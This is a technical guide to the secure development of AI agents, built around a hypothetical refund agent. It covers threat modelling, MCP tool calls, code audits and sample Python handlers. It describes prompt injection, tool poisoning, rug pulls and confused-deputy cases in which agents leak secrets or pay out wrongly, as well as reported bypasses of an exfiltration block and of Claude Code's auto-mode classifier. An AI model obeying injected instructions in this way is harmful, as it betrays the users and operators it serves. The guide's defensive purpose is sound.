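# Secure development of AI agents: design review, supply-chain review, testing, staged release and rollback

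## Background: agents, their parts and the stages of secure development

A secure development lifecycle is a way of building software that includes security work at every stage, from the first design to fixing faults after release. Most software development models include little about security, so organisations have to add it to whichever model they use. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give three reasons for doing so: released software has fewer vulnerabilities, the remaining ones do less damage, and the same kinds of flaw are less likely to recur. They add that addressing security earlier generally costs less, a principle engineers call shifting left.

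An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Its behaviour depends on its code, its prompts, the descriptions of its tools and often programs that other companies run. Secure development of agents means extending the practices of secure software development to all of these.

### Where secure development lifecycles came from

The best-known lifecycle, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), began at Microsoft. Around the end of 2001, the engineer Michael Howard explained security vulnerabilities to Bill Gates and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) traces the company-wide Trustworthy Computing memo of January 2002 partly to that meeting. Within months, product teams were holding "security pushes", short periods of threat modelling, code review and security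 testing late in development. By 2004, according to Microsoft's timeline, the company had turned these pushes into a permanent process, the SDL.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process phase by phase. During requirements, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, and together they set security goals. During design, the product team documents the attack surface (everything an attacker could reach) and writes threat models, which list the assets, the ways to reach them, the likely harms and the countermeasures. Developers then follow coding standards, scan the code with automated tools, test it with malformed inputs and review it by hand. Once the software is functionally complete, a security push follows. Two to six months before completion, the central team, which is independent of the developers, carries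 out a Final Security Review. After release, the teams study each reported vulnerability and change the process that allowed it.

The Microsoft security team ranked threat modelling as the most valuable component of the SDL. It had a lower opinion of penetration testing, in which specialists attack the nearly finished product, because finding many bugs that late is a sign that the earlier stages failed. The early results looked good. Windows Server 2003, the first operating system built with most of the SDL, had fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 did in its first year, and its web server had one bulletin in two years. Lipner and Howard rightly called conclusive claims premature. They compared successive products from one company over short periods, and the counts were small, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the SDL from that of other changes between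 versions.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) applies the same ideas to organisations of any kind. Version 1.1, released in February 2022, has four groups of practices: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities. The framework specifies outcomes and lets each organisation choose its tools. In the version 1.2 draft, Booth and colleagues add a practice on reliable updates, which includes releasing updates in stages and returning to an earlier version when one fails.

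*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a supplement for generative AI, published in July 2024 in response to a US executive order. It is intended for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and buyers of those systems. Much of the added guidance concerns the model itself. Producers should check training data for tampering, guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and retest a model after retraining it. Other additions apply directly to an agent's developer, such as validating all inputs and outputs, and deciding in advance when to stop using a model or go back to a previous version.

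The supplement has two limits for anyone building an agent. First, a company that rents its model has neither the training data nor the weights, so only its supplier can do the tasks that involve them, and the company can only require those tasks by contract. Second, the supplement excludes deployment and operation, when an agent reads text from strangers and acts on it. Governments published guidance specifically on agents in 2026.

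### A refund agent and its parts

The running example is a hypothetical online retailer whose support agent handles 100,000 sessions a day. In each session the agent reads a customer's ticket, looks up the order, issues a refund if one is due and emails the customer. The retailer wrote the order and refund tools itself. The agent sends email through another company's server, which it reaches over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Agents use MCP to find and call external tools.

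| Part | What it is | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads the input and chooses the next step | Rented from a model provider |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the developer | The refund policy |
| Tool definition | The name, description and parameter schema of a tool, which the model reads when it decides what to call | "Issue refund", with an order number and an amount |
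| Tool handler | The code that runs when the model calls a tool | The function that instructs the payment system |
| MCP server | A program, local or remote, that offers tools over MCP | The third-party email service |
| Plugin | An installable package that adds tools, instructions or code | A connector to the ticket system |
| Skill | A folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a kind of task | How to handle damaged goods |
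| Memory | Text that the agent keeps for later use | Notes on a customer's past complaints |
| Credentials | The keys, tokens and accounts that give the agent access to other systems | A token that can issue refunds |

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the whole agent as the software under development because its behaviour comes from how its parts interact. For example, a correct refund handler still pays out wrongly if the system prompt misstates the refund policy.

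### One tool call, from request to action

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken.

1. The client, which is the retailer's program around the model, collects the tool definitions. It already has those for the order and refund tools. For email it sends the MCP server a request named `tools/list`. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, each definition that comes back contains a name, a description and a schema for the inputs, and may also have a display title and icons.
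2. The client assembles the model's input: the system prompt, the tool definitions, the ticket and any relevant memory. To the model, all of this is one sequence of text.
3. The model looks up the order with one tool call and, having read the result, writes another: the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. So far this is only text, and no money has moved.
4. The client passes the call to the refund handler. The handler uses the retailer's credentials to instruct the payment system, and the text becomes an action.
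5. The client adds the handler's result to the model's input. The model reads it and asks for the email tool. This time the client sends a `tools/call` request to the third-party server, whose own handler sends the message. The loop continues until the model has no more calls to make.

Step 4 is the last point at which ordinary code can reject a request. A handler that rejects any refund larger than the order's price will do so regardless of the ticket's wording, whereas a limit that appears only in the system prompt depends on the model following it.

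Two details of the protocol affect security. Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped sessions in its July 2026 revision, so each request now carries its protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. A server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Because the handle passes through the model, a carefully written handler will not accept it as proof of the caller's identity.

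The list of tools can also change while the agent is in service. The draft Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time and to depend on the caller's permissions, but not to differ from one connection to the next. A hostile server can break this rule, so the retailer cannot assume that the tool definitions it reviewed in March are the ones its agent reads in June.

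### What ordinary practice misses

Most established practices for secure software development still apply to agents. Booth and colleagues note in the 2024 supplement that AI systems face many of the same risks as other digital systems. For example, a handler that passes unchecked input to a database is as dangerous behind an agent as behind a web form.

Text changes an agent's behaviour, as code does. Ge and colleagues observe that a change to a prompt or a tool can alter how the whole system acts, including behaviour that its developers had already accepted. Yet a team that reviews every line of its payment code may let a product manager edit the system prompt in a web console. The code scanners in Microsoft's original SDL looked for flaws such as buffer overruns, so they would not detect an English sentence that widens the refund policy.

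Outputs also vary between runs. The same ticket can lead to different tool calls, so passing a test once is much weaker evidence than it would be for conventional code. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious mistake in one session out of 10,000. At 100,000 sessions a day, it would make about ten such mistakes daily, but there is about a 99% chance that none would occur in a test of 100 independent sessions.

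The largest gap arises because text from outsiders enters the model's input. Conventional software has fairly clear trust boundaries, the points where data or authority passes between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees. Microsoft (2026) argues that AI systems collapse these boundaries, because prompts, plugins, retrieved data, memory and external services all feed the same model. This is a vendor's analysis without measurements, but the tool call above supports it, because the retailer's policy and the stranger's ticket reach the model in the same form. Microsoft also warns that model updates and new tools arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle. It has extended its SDL to cover, among other things, threat modelling for AI, protection of memory, agents' identities and permissions, and ways to shut a system down safely.

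Three attacks exploit this mixing of trusted and untrusted text:

- Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A ticket could contain a sentence posing as a message from the retailer's finance team that approves a refund.
- Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. The email server's description of its own tool could include directions that have nothing to do with email. The model reads them in every session that loads the tool, even if it never calls it.
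- A rug pull is a harmful change to a component after someone has reviewed and approved it. The email server could behave well for months and then change its definitions or its code, either because its owner turned hostile or because an intruder took over the owner's account.

### The stages in order

The stages below follow the order of a first release. A later change goes back to the stage it affects. For example, a new line in the system prompt goes back to review and testing, and a new tool goes back to design.

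1. Design review takes in the agent's purpose, its list of parts and a map of where data flows. It produces a threat model, with the trust boundaries marked, and a decision about which permissions the agent needs. For the refund agent, one outcome might be a cap on refunds that the handler enforces.
2. Code and prompt review takes in the threat model along with the handlers, system prompt and tool definitions that the team has written. It produces approved versions of each and a list of faults to fix.
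3. Supply-chain review takes in everything that outsiders wrote: the MCP servers, plugins, skills and software libraries. Developers often install these from a registry, a public catalogue that some operators call a marketplace. The review produces a list of approved components and, where possible, pins them. Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version, ideally by a cryptographic digest, a short value computed from the content that changes if the content does. It is a defence against drift, which is change over time in what a server contains or advertises while its name stays the same. A remote server is harder to pin, since its code runs on someone else's machine.
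4. Testing takes in the assembled agent and a set of cases drawn from the threat model, including attempts at prompt injection. It produces failure rates. Teams can make some of these tests a CI gate: an automated test in continuous integration (CI), the system that checks each proposed change, that the change must pass before the team merges or releases it.
5. Staged release takes in a version that passed, together with its release manifest, a record of the exact model, prompt, tool definitions, dependencies, settings and permissions that make it up. In a shadow run, the new version works on real inputs while the team blocks or simulates its actions. A canary release then gives it a small share of traffic; for the refund agent, 1% would be 1,000 sessions a day. The stage produces either a full release or a rollback, which restores an earlier release after someone finds a fault. Rollback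 restores the software but does not bring back refunds already paid.
6. Access review takes in the accounts, tokens and permissions that the agent holds, and records of their use. It is a scheduled check of whether the agent still needs each one, and it produces a list of permissions to remove. If the retailer moves refunds above $200 to human staff, the agent's token should lose the power to issue them.

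### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these practices. Analysis of a system's design shows what could go wrong and why, but not how often. A code audit finds actual flaws in the programs the auditors read, whether or not anyone has exploited them. A registry census measures how common a flaw or a change is across a whole catalogue, though many of the servers listed may be unused.

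Controlled tests come closest to measuring whether a defence works, because the experimenter can run the same attacks with and without it. Their results hold for the attacks and models tested, but a real attacker will try other attacks. One successful attack demonstration can refute a claim that something is safe, but it does not show how often the attack would succeed elsewhere.

Incident reports establish that harm occurred outside the laboratory. They come only from organisations that noticed the harm and chose to publish, so counting them gives a poor estimate of how much harm occurs. Production reports, in which companies describe their own operations, show that a practice is workable at scale but seldom include a comparison group; Microsoft's early SDL figures had this weakness. Surveys record what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do.

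Ge and colleagues found that research on engineering agents concentrates on testing and gives the least attention to requirements, which define what an agent should and should not do. The papers they reviewed often included controlled evaluations, but less often included evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation.

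## Threat models: finding trust boundaries at design review

A design review takes place before anyone has written much code, when it is still easy to move a permission from one part of the agent to another. Its main product is the threat model. Most of the method for writing one is the same for agents as for conventional software, but the trust boundaries are in different places because a model can turn text from a stranger into a call to the payment system.

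### The steps of a review

For the refund agent, a review could run as follows.

1. Draw the data flows. The team puts every part of the agent on one diagram, with an arrow for each path along which data or authority travels. Tool results, tool definitions and memory all need arrows running back into the model, since the model reads them as input.
2. Mark the trust boundaries on the arrows. The customer writes the ticket and the retailer controls the agent, so a boundary lies between the ticket and the model.
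3. List the threats at each boundary. A checklist helps here, because a team without one tends to think of whatever attack it read about last.
4. Choose a control for each threat and decide where it goes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. One of its examples is a payment action that enforces a threshold.
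5. Record what remains. For each threat, the team writes down the risk that the control leaves, the person who accepts that risk, and the changes that would reopen the review, such as a new tool.

OpenAI also suggests identifying an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the refund limit appears only in the system prompt, the maximum is every refund the agent's token can authorise. Capping the amount is not always enough. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a lapsing software subscription and pays to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract nobody asked the agent to sign. The review therefore has to define the task as well as the spending limit.

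### STRIDE and MAESTRO

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, originally from Microsoft. The team goes through all six at each boundary.

| Category | Meaning | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another person or program | A fake server copies the email provider's name |
| Tampering | Someone alters data, code or instructions | A ticket contains injected instructions |
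| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and no record can settle the matter | The logs show a refund but not the ticket that led to it |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not have it | The agent emails one customer's address to another |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable or ruinously expensive | A ticket sends the agent into a long loop of tool calls |
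| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains a power they were not given | A customer gets the agent to issue a refund that is not due |

Prompt injection starts as tampering with the model's input and can end as any of the other five threats, so it does not fit in one row. Repudiation matters more for agents than for most software, and it is easy to overlook. The payment system receives the same token with every refund, so its own records cannot show whether a request was honest or injected. The retailer has to log the ticket, the tool call and the result together.

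Reviewers apply STRIDE to one boundary at a time, but an attack on an agent often crosses several, and the model's output at run time determines which. To address this, MAESTRO, a framework that the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) is developing, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model at the bottom to the ecosystem of other agents and services at the top. The layers between include agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, observability and compliance. Reviewers place each threat in a layer and then trace how it could spread to others. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) traces one such path, in which a user's text changes the model's output, the agent framework turns that output into a tool call, and the tool acts on outside systems.

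In the refund agent, the same path could continue into memory. A note saying "finance has approved refunds for this customer" would influence sessions long after the original ticket was closed. A STRIDE review could list each of these steps separately. The layers give reviewers a reason to connect the steps and look for the one place where a check would break the whole path. But the layers are not sharply defined. Leath and Huang put tool execution in the agent-framework layer in one passage and in the layer above it in another. This inconsistency does little harm if the layers are used as a checklist, but it would make counts of threats per layer nearly meaningless.

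### Scoring the threats to MCP

The most detailed public threat model of MCP is in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the New York Institute of Technology. They divided an MCP system into five components: the host application with its client, the language model, the MCP server, external data stores and the authorisation server. Drawing partly on earlier lists, they recorded 57 threats and gave each a STRIDE category. Of these, 22 are tampering, 16 information disclosure, seven denial of service, six spoofing, five elevation of privilege and one repudiation.

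They then scored each threat with DREAD, another Microsoft method, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 0 to 10 each and adds the ratings. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50 (10 + 7.5 + 9 + 10 + 10). Scores of 40 or more count as critical.

| Threat | DREAD score |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 50 |
| Command injection (input that reaches a system command unchecked) | 47.5 |
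| Tool poisoning | 46.5 |
| Remote code execution | 45 |
| Access without authentication | 44 |
| Denial of service against a server | 42.5 |
| Confused deputy | 42 |
| Poisoned configuration files | 39 |
| Rug pull | 34.5 |
| Overly broad permissions | 21 |
| Insufficient audit records | 15 |
| Exposed configuration files | 10 |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective, and the bottom row shows how much that matters. They say the exposed files contain API keys and authentication tokens, yet they rated both the damage and the number of affected users as zero. The theft of client credentials and tokens, which they listed as a separate threat, scored 38.5. A team that followed this ranking would deal with leaked keys last. Adding the ratings also gives ease of discovery the same weight as damage, and nothing in the method justifies this. DREAD scores are useful for starting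 a discussion about priorities, but they should not determine its outcome.

The researchers also tested seven MCP clients in November 2025 by connecting them to a malicious server on a local machine and making ordinary requests, such as adding two numbers. Poisoned tool definitions were meant to make the client read sensitive files, log the user's activity, display a misleading link or run a script from the internet. Of the 28 combinations of client and attack, the researchers judged 16 safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. The code editor Cursor failed all four tests, and the coding assistant Cline failed the script test. Both ran the script after being explicitly told to, which is a milder failure than obeying a hidden instruction.

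Five of the seven clients did not check tool definitions before passing them to the model, and the other two checked them only partially. Several attacks failed because the model refused. Client developers cannot rely on such refusals, since the next model may behave differently. The tests also cannot rank the clients reliably. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI ran a Google model and Cursor used its default mix of models, so some of the differences may come from the models. The tests gave each combination one verdict rather than a failure rate, and the software has since changed. They do show that, in late 2025, a request to add two numbers could lead a widely used client to disclose the contents of private files.

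### The confused deputy

A deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of others. It becomes a confused deputy when someone without that authority gets the program to misuse it. The refund agent is an obvious candidate because it can instruct the payment system and customers cannot. When an injected ticket leads to a refund, the payment system confirms that the agent's token is valid and pays without checking who originated the request. Huang and colleagues list the same failure in MCP servers that do not verify which credentials belong to which requester.

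Snyk, which sells security tools, includes a small demonstration in *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026). A support agent has one tool that reads the logs of failed software builds and another that posts comments to a public page. An attacker hides instructions in the description of a proposed code change, and the agent copies secret keys from the logs into a public comment. Both tools work as designed and the credentials are valid, so there is no bug for a code scanner to find. A data-flow diagram shows the problem, which is a path from private logs through the model to a public page with no check along the way.

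In another of Snyk's examples, a user asks for a report on the top customers to be shared on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The coordinating agent chooses a public channel before another agent has fetched the data, and a third agent then posts customers' names, email addresses and balances. Snyk calls the posting agent a confused deputy, which stretches the term because the example has no attacker. Whether or not the term fits, the missing control is a check at the handover that considers where the data came from and where it is going. Both examples are hypothetical, so they show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

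The usual remedy is to send the requester's authority with the request. The retailer's client can attach the logged-in customer's identity to every call it passes to a handler, and the handler can reject any order that belongs to someone else. As with the handles that MCP servers issue, the identity must not pass through the model, where an injected ticket could change it.

### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

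Checking identity does not help when the agent legitimately holds data that an attacker wants. According to Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Models follow instructions wherever these appear in the input, so an attacker who can place text there can tell the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Willison does not trust filters to stop it, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past them.

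Good evidence supports that distrust. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

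The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A fraudulent refund takes money and need not reveal anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

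An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, but with a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta gives hypothetical examples. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms, so it runs in a sealed-off browser without the user's logged-in accounts. An internal coding agent changes production systems, so it reads only material from authors the company trusts. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session, for example by reading the internet first and losing its outgoing connection before it opens internal systems.

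Meta's first diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that combines untrusted input with the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters, so an agent without access to them can change only things of little consequence. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what a team counts as sensitive. A retailer that does not count its public product pages as sensitive could follow the rule and still let strangers rewrite them.

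Memory creates a similar problem because the rule applies to one session at a time. An agent could read an injected ticket in one session, save part of it as a note, and act on the note in a later session that contains no obviously untrusted input. Under a cautious reading of the rule, writing to memory is a change of state, and any note based on a ticket is untrusted input.

Closing the outgoing channel is also harder than it sounds. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes how the web tool in Anthropic's Claude blocked addresses that the model had put together itself but allowed links found on pages the tool had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since removed the exception. Willison prefers Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests with fixed rules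 rather than a model's judgement. OpenAI's chief information security officer says it reduces functionality somewhat and is meant for people at elevated risk.

### When approval fails

The Rule of Two falls back on human approval, which performed poorly in the best available test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces such prompts. Even so, in ordinary use people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans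 it presents, which suggests that they exercise judgement when the question is substantial. The retailer should therefore ask its staff to approve actions rarely, and ask about things they can assess.

An automated check might do better. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the testers had optimised those attacks against an older model, and a real attacker would optimise against the current one. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he says works 80% of the time. A classifier seems to review better than a tired person, but it does not give the firm guarantee that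 a limit in code does.

Approval can also cover more than the person intended. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs inside code editors. In versions before 1.65.0 of Language Servers for AWS, a component the assistant relies on, commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically after a developer opened a malicious project and accepted the prompt to trust it. AWS classes this flaw, CVE-2026-12957, as improper enforcement of a trust boundary.

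The mistake is easy to see on a data-flow diagram. Whoever created the project wrote the configuration files, but their commands run on the developer's machine. The only control at that boundary was a question about the project as a whole. A separate approval that showed the command would have been a better control. A related flaw, CVE-2026-12958, let a file-system shortcut inside a project lead to files outside the trusted folder. AWS fixed both flaws by version 1.69.0 and offered no workaround, so users had to upgrade.

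Huang and colleagues had described a very similar threat three months earlier, in which a malicious MCP configuration file in a repository loads when a developer opens the project. They scored it 39, one point below critical. A general checklist can evidently include the right threat, but someone still has to apply it to the right data flow in the design.

### The refund agent's threat table

In the retailer's first design, the refund limit is a sentence in the system prompt. The agent reads strangers' tickets, can see order records, pays refunds and sends email, so it has all three properties in the Rule of Two. Human approval for everything is unrealistic because, at 30 seconds for each of 100,000 sessions a day, it would take about 830 hours of work daily, or more than 100 full-time staff. The reviewers produce this table instead.

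| Boundary | Threat | Control | Remaining risk, and who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to model | Injected instructions (tampering) | No reliable one; the controls below limit the effect | Wrong or strange replies; head of support |
| Model to order handler | Request for someone else's order (information disclosure) | Handler returns only the logged-in customer's orders | Hijacked customer accounts; head of fraud |
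| Model to refund handler | Refund that is not due or is too large (elevation of privilege) | Handler checks the owner, price, earlier refunds and a $200 limit | False claims up to $200; head of fraud |
| Refund handler to payment system | Stolen token (spoofing) | Short-lived token that can only issue refunds and never enters the model's input | Misuse until the token expires; payments manager |
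| Email server to model | Poisoned or altered tool definition (tampering) | Client loads only the definition that reviewers approved | Changes in the provider's own code; head of security |
| Model to email server | Private data in a message (information disclosure) | Client sets the recipient and fills in a template | The provider sees names and addresses; privacy officer |
| One session to the next, through memory | Injected text that persists (tampering) | Memory holds fixed fields and no free text | Wrong values in a field; head of support |
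| Model to all tools | Endless calls (denial of service) | Client stops the session after 20 calls | Some long cases go to staff; head of support |
| Agent to logs | Refund that nobody can trace (repudiation) | Client logs the ticket, call and result together | Logs contain personal data; privacy officer |

The largest change is to the refund handler. It takes the customer's identity from the client, looks up the order and adds the requested amount to any earlier refunds. It rejects the request if the total exceeds the order's price, and passes requests over $200 to a staff member. An injected ticket may still cause the model to request a $5,000 refund, but the handler will not send that request to the payment system.

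Even with a limit on each refund, a thousand successful fraudulent tickets could cost up to $200,000 in a day, so the review adds a daily ceiling, beyond which all refunds go to staff. This creates a new threat, because an attacker who uses up the ceiling delays everyone else's refunds. The payments manager has to choose between the two risks, and writing the choice down shows that it was deliberate.

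For email, the model now chooses a template, and the client fills in the order details and the address on file. Since a session contains only one customer's data and can write only to that customer, an injected ticket cannot steal anyone else's data. The agent still reads untrusted text and pays out money, so it complies with the Rule of Two only if the handler's checks count as reliable validation. They do for ownership and amounts, provided the handler has no flaws and the token stays as narrow as it was at launch. The handler cannot check whether the lamp arrived broken, so a customer who lies about that may receive up to $200, as might one who lies to a human clerk.

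### Automated tools and the limits of analysis

A threat model goes out of date as soon as someone adds a tool. Leath and Huang built TITO, a scanner that generates a threat model from an agent's code. They ran it on a representative agent with access to a command line, files, the web, a database and outgoing notifications. In about three seconds, it identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats, including a path with no permission check from a user's message through the model to all of those tools. TITO can also run on each proposed code change and report only the threats that the change introduces. This is probably its best use, because it can prompt a new design review when developers did not realise they needed one.

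Leath and Huang do not measure TITO's accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the nine threats an expert would confirm or how many threats it missed. They write that every agent with tool access has critical findings. That may well be true, but if so, having critical findings does not distinguish a careful design from a careless one. For one moderately complex agent, the scanner produced 204 recommendations, far more than a design review can discuss. It also works mainly from code, so it cannot judge whether $200 is the right limit.

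Threat models made by people have the same gap in their evidence. Huang and colleagues' 57 threats may be the right ones, but the list doesn't show that no threats are missing, and a DREAD score doesn't measure how often a threat occurs. A fair comparison would give several teams the same agent with known flaws, with some teams using STRIDE, some MAESTRO and some no method. It would measure how many flaws each team found, how many false alarms it raised, and how closely teams using the same method agreed. Neither Huang and colleagues' scoring nor Leath and Huang's scan includes such a comparison.

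Individual rows of a threat model are much easier to check. The refund agent's table predicts that the handler will send a $201 refund request to staff, and that a lookup of another customer's order will return nothing. OpenAI recommends testing with harmful instructions hidden in useful content, and tracing the attempt to the affected system to confirm the boundary holds. For the retailer, that means checking the payment system's records as well as the agent's reply.

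## Code audits: reviewing tool handlers and prompts

The refund agent's threat table depends heavily on one function, the refund handler. A code audit checks whether that function works as described in the table. Prompts and tool definitions also need review.

### How to read a handler

The reviewer assumes that an attacker chose every argument to a tool handler, because the model writes the arguments and instructions injected into a ticket can control what it writes. Checking types helps only a little, because a harmless file path and a harmful one are both strings.

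1. List every tool and find the function behind it. This is harder than it sounds for software. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that static analysers, which examine code without running it, look for the explicit routes by which input enters a web application. They often miss MCP handlers, because servers register tools in many different ways.
2. Follow each argument to any sensitive operation, such as a shell command, file access, a network request, a database query or a payment. A flaw is "taint-style" if untrusted input reaches such an operation without an adequate check.
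3. Find the check that stands in between, and look for a value that would pass it and still do harm.
4. Ask whose identity and credentials the operation uses, and where the handler got them.
5. Read what the handler returns, since the model will read it next. An error message that includes a database password puts the password in the model's input.
6. Consider the tools together.

A reviewer who checks each tool handler separately can miss attacks that combine tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file. Each handler looks reasonable alone, and neither calls the other, so the connection doesn't appear in the code. The researchers confirmed 19 such chains in nine of the 100 servers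 they sampled. Each attack failed when they ran only the last tool in the chain.

### Five flaws and their fixes

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. They include 27 cases of command injection, nine of path traversal, three of server-side request forgery and two of SQL injection. The counts reflect what people looked for and reported, so the true mix may differ.

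Command injection happens when a handler builds a shell command by joining text and the shell treats part of an argument as a second command. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a case in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the destination path into a command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted path gave an attacker full control of the container. Handlers can prevent this by avoiding the shell: they can write files with the language's own file functions and, when they must start another program, pass its arguments as a list. A blocklist of dangerous words is a poor substitute.

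Path traversal happens when a path leads outside the folder a tool is supposed to use, either through parent-folder references (`../`) or through a symbolic link. The handler should resolve the path to its real location, then check that this location is inside the allowed folder. Checking only that the path starts with `/data/orders` is not enough, because `/data/orders-old` would also pass. Where possible, the model should supply a document number, and the handler should look up the path.

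In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker could not reach directly. The usual targets are internal pages and the cloud provider's metadata service, which can return credentials. Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to text, originally checked only that the address was not empty. Its maintainer then restricted the tool to web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that the new check could be bypassed. Such checks often fail because a permitted page redirects to a forbidden one, or because a domain name points to a different machine by the time the server fetches the page. A short list of permitted destinations is safer. If a tool must be able to fetch any public page, the handler should check the address it actually connects to, repeat the check after every redirect, and run on a network that blocks internal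 services.

SQL injection has the same cause as command injection, except that the text goes to a database. The standard fix is a parameterised query, which sends the query and the values separately so that the database never interprets a value as part of the query. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found SQL injection in a document-search tool by submitting a harmless test value that made the response much larger than normal. A parameterised query can still fetch another customer's order, because it does not check permission.

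In token passthrough, an MCP server receives an access token from its client and forwards it to another service without checking that the token was issued for the server. A token stolen elsewhere may then work on this server, and the other service's logs don't show whether a request came from the server or its client. MCP's authorisation rules forbid this. The server should reject any token not issued for it and obtain a separate token with narrower permissions for the other service.

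### The refund handler in two versions

Here is a first draft of the refund handler in Python.

```python
def issue_refund(args):
    order = db.fetch_one(
        f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '{args['order_id']}'")
    payments.refund(order.payment_id, args["amount"])
    return "Refund issued"
```

This handler works in a demonstration, but it permits SQL injection, refunds anyone's order for any amount any number of times, and keeps no record. The corrected version is longer, mostly because it includes the refund policy.

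```python
class RefundArgs(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid", strict=True)
    order_id: str = Field(pattern=r"^[0-9]{8}$")
    amount_cents: int = Field(gt=0)

def issue_refund(raw_args, session):  # session: set by the client
    audit.write("request", session.ticket_id,
                session.customer_id, raw_args)
    args = RefundArgs.model_validate(raw_args)
    with db.transaction():
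        order = db.fetch_one(
            "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s "
            "AND customer_id = %s FOR UPDATE",
            (args.order_id, session.customer_id))
        if order is None:
            result = "rejected: order not found"
        else:
            total = order.refunded_cents + args.amount_cents
            if total > order.price_cents:
                result = "rejected: exceeds order price"
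            elif total > 20_000:
                result = "needs staff approval"
            else:
                db.execute(
                    "UPDATE orders SET refunded_cents = %s "
                    "WHERE id = %s", (total, order.id))
                result = "approved"
    if result == "approved":
        payments.refund(order.payment_id, args.amount_cents)
    audit.write("result", session.ticket_id, result)
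    return result
```

The schema accepts an eight-digit order number and a positive whole number of cents, and rejects any extra field. The customer's identity comes from the client, as the design review required. The tool returns the same answer for someone else's order as for an order that does not exist, so the reply reveals nothing about other customers.

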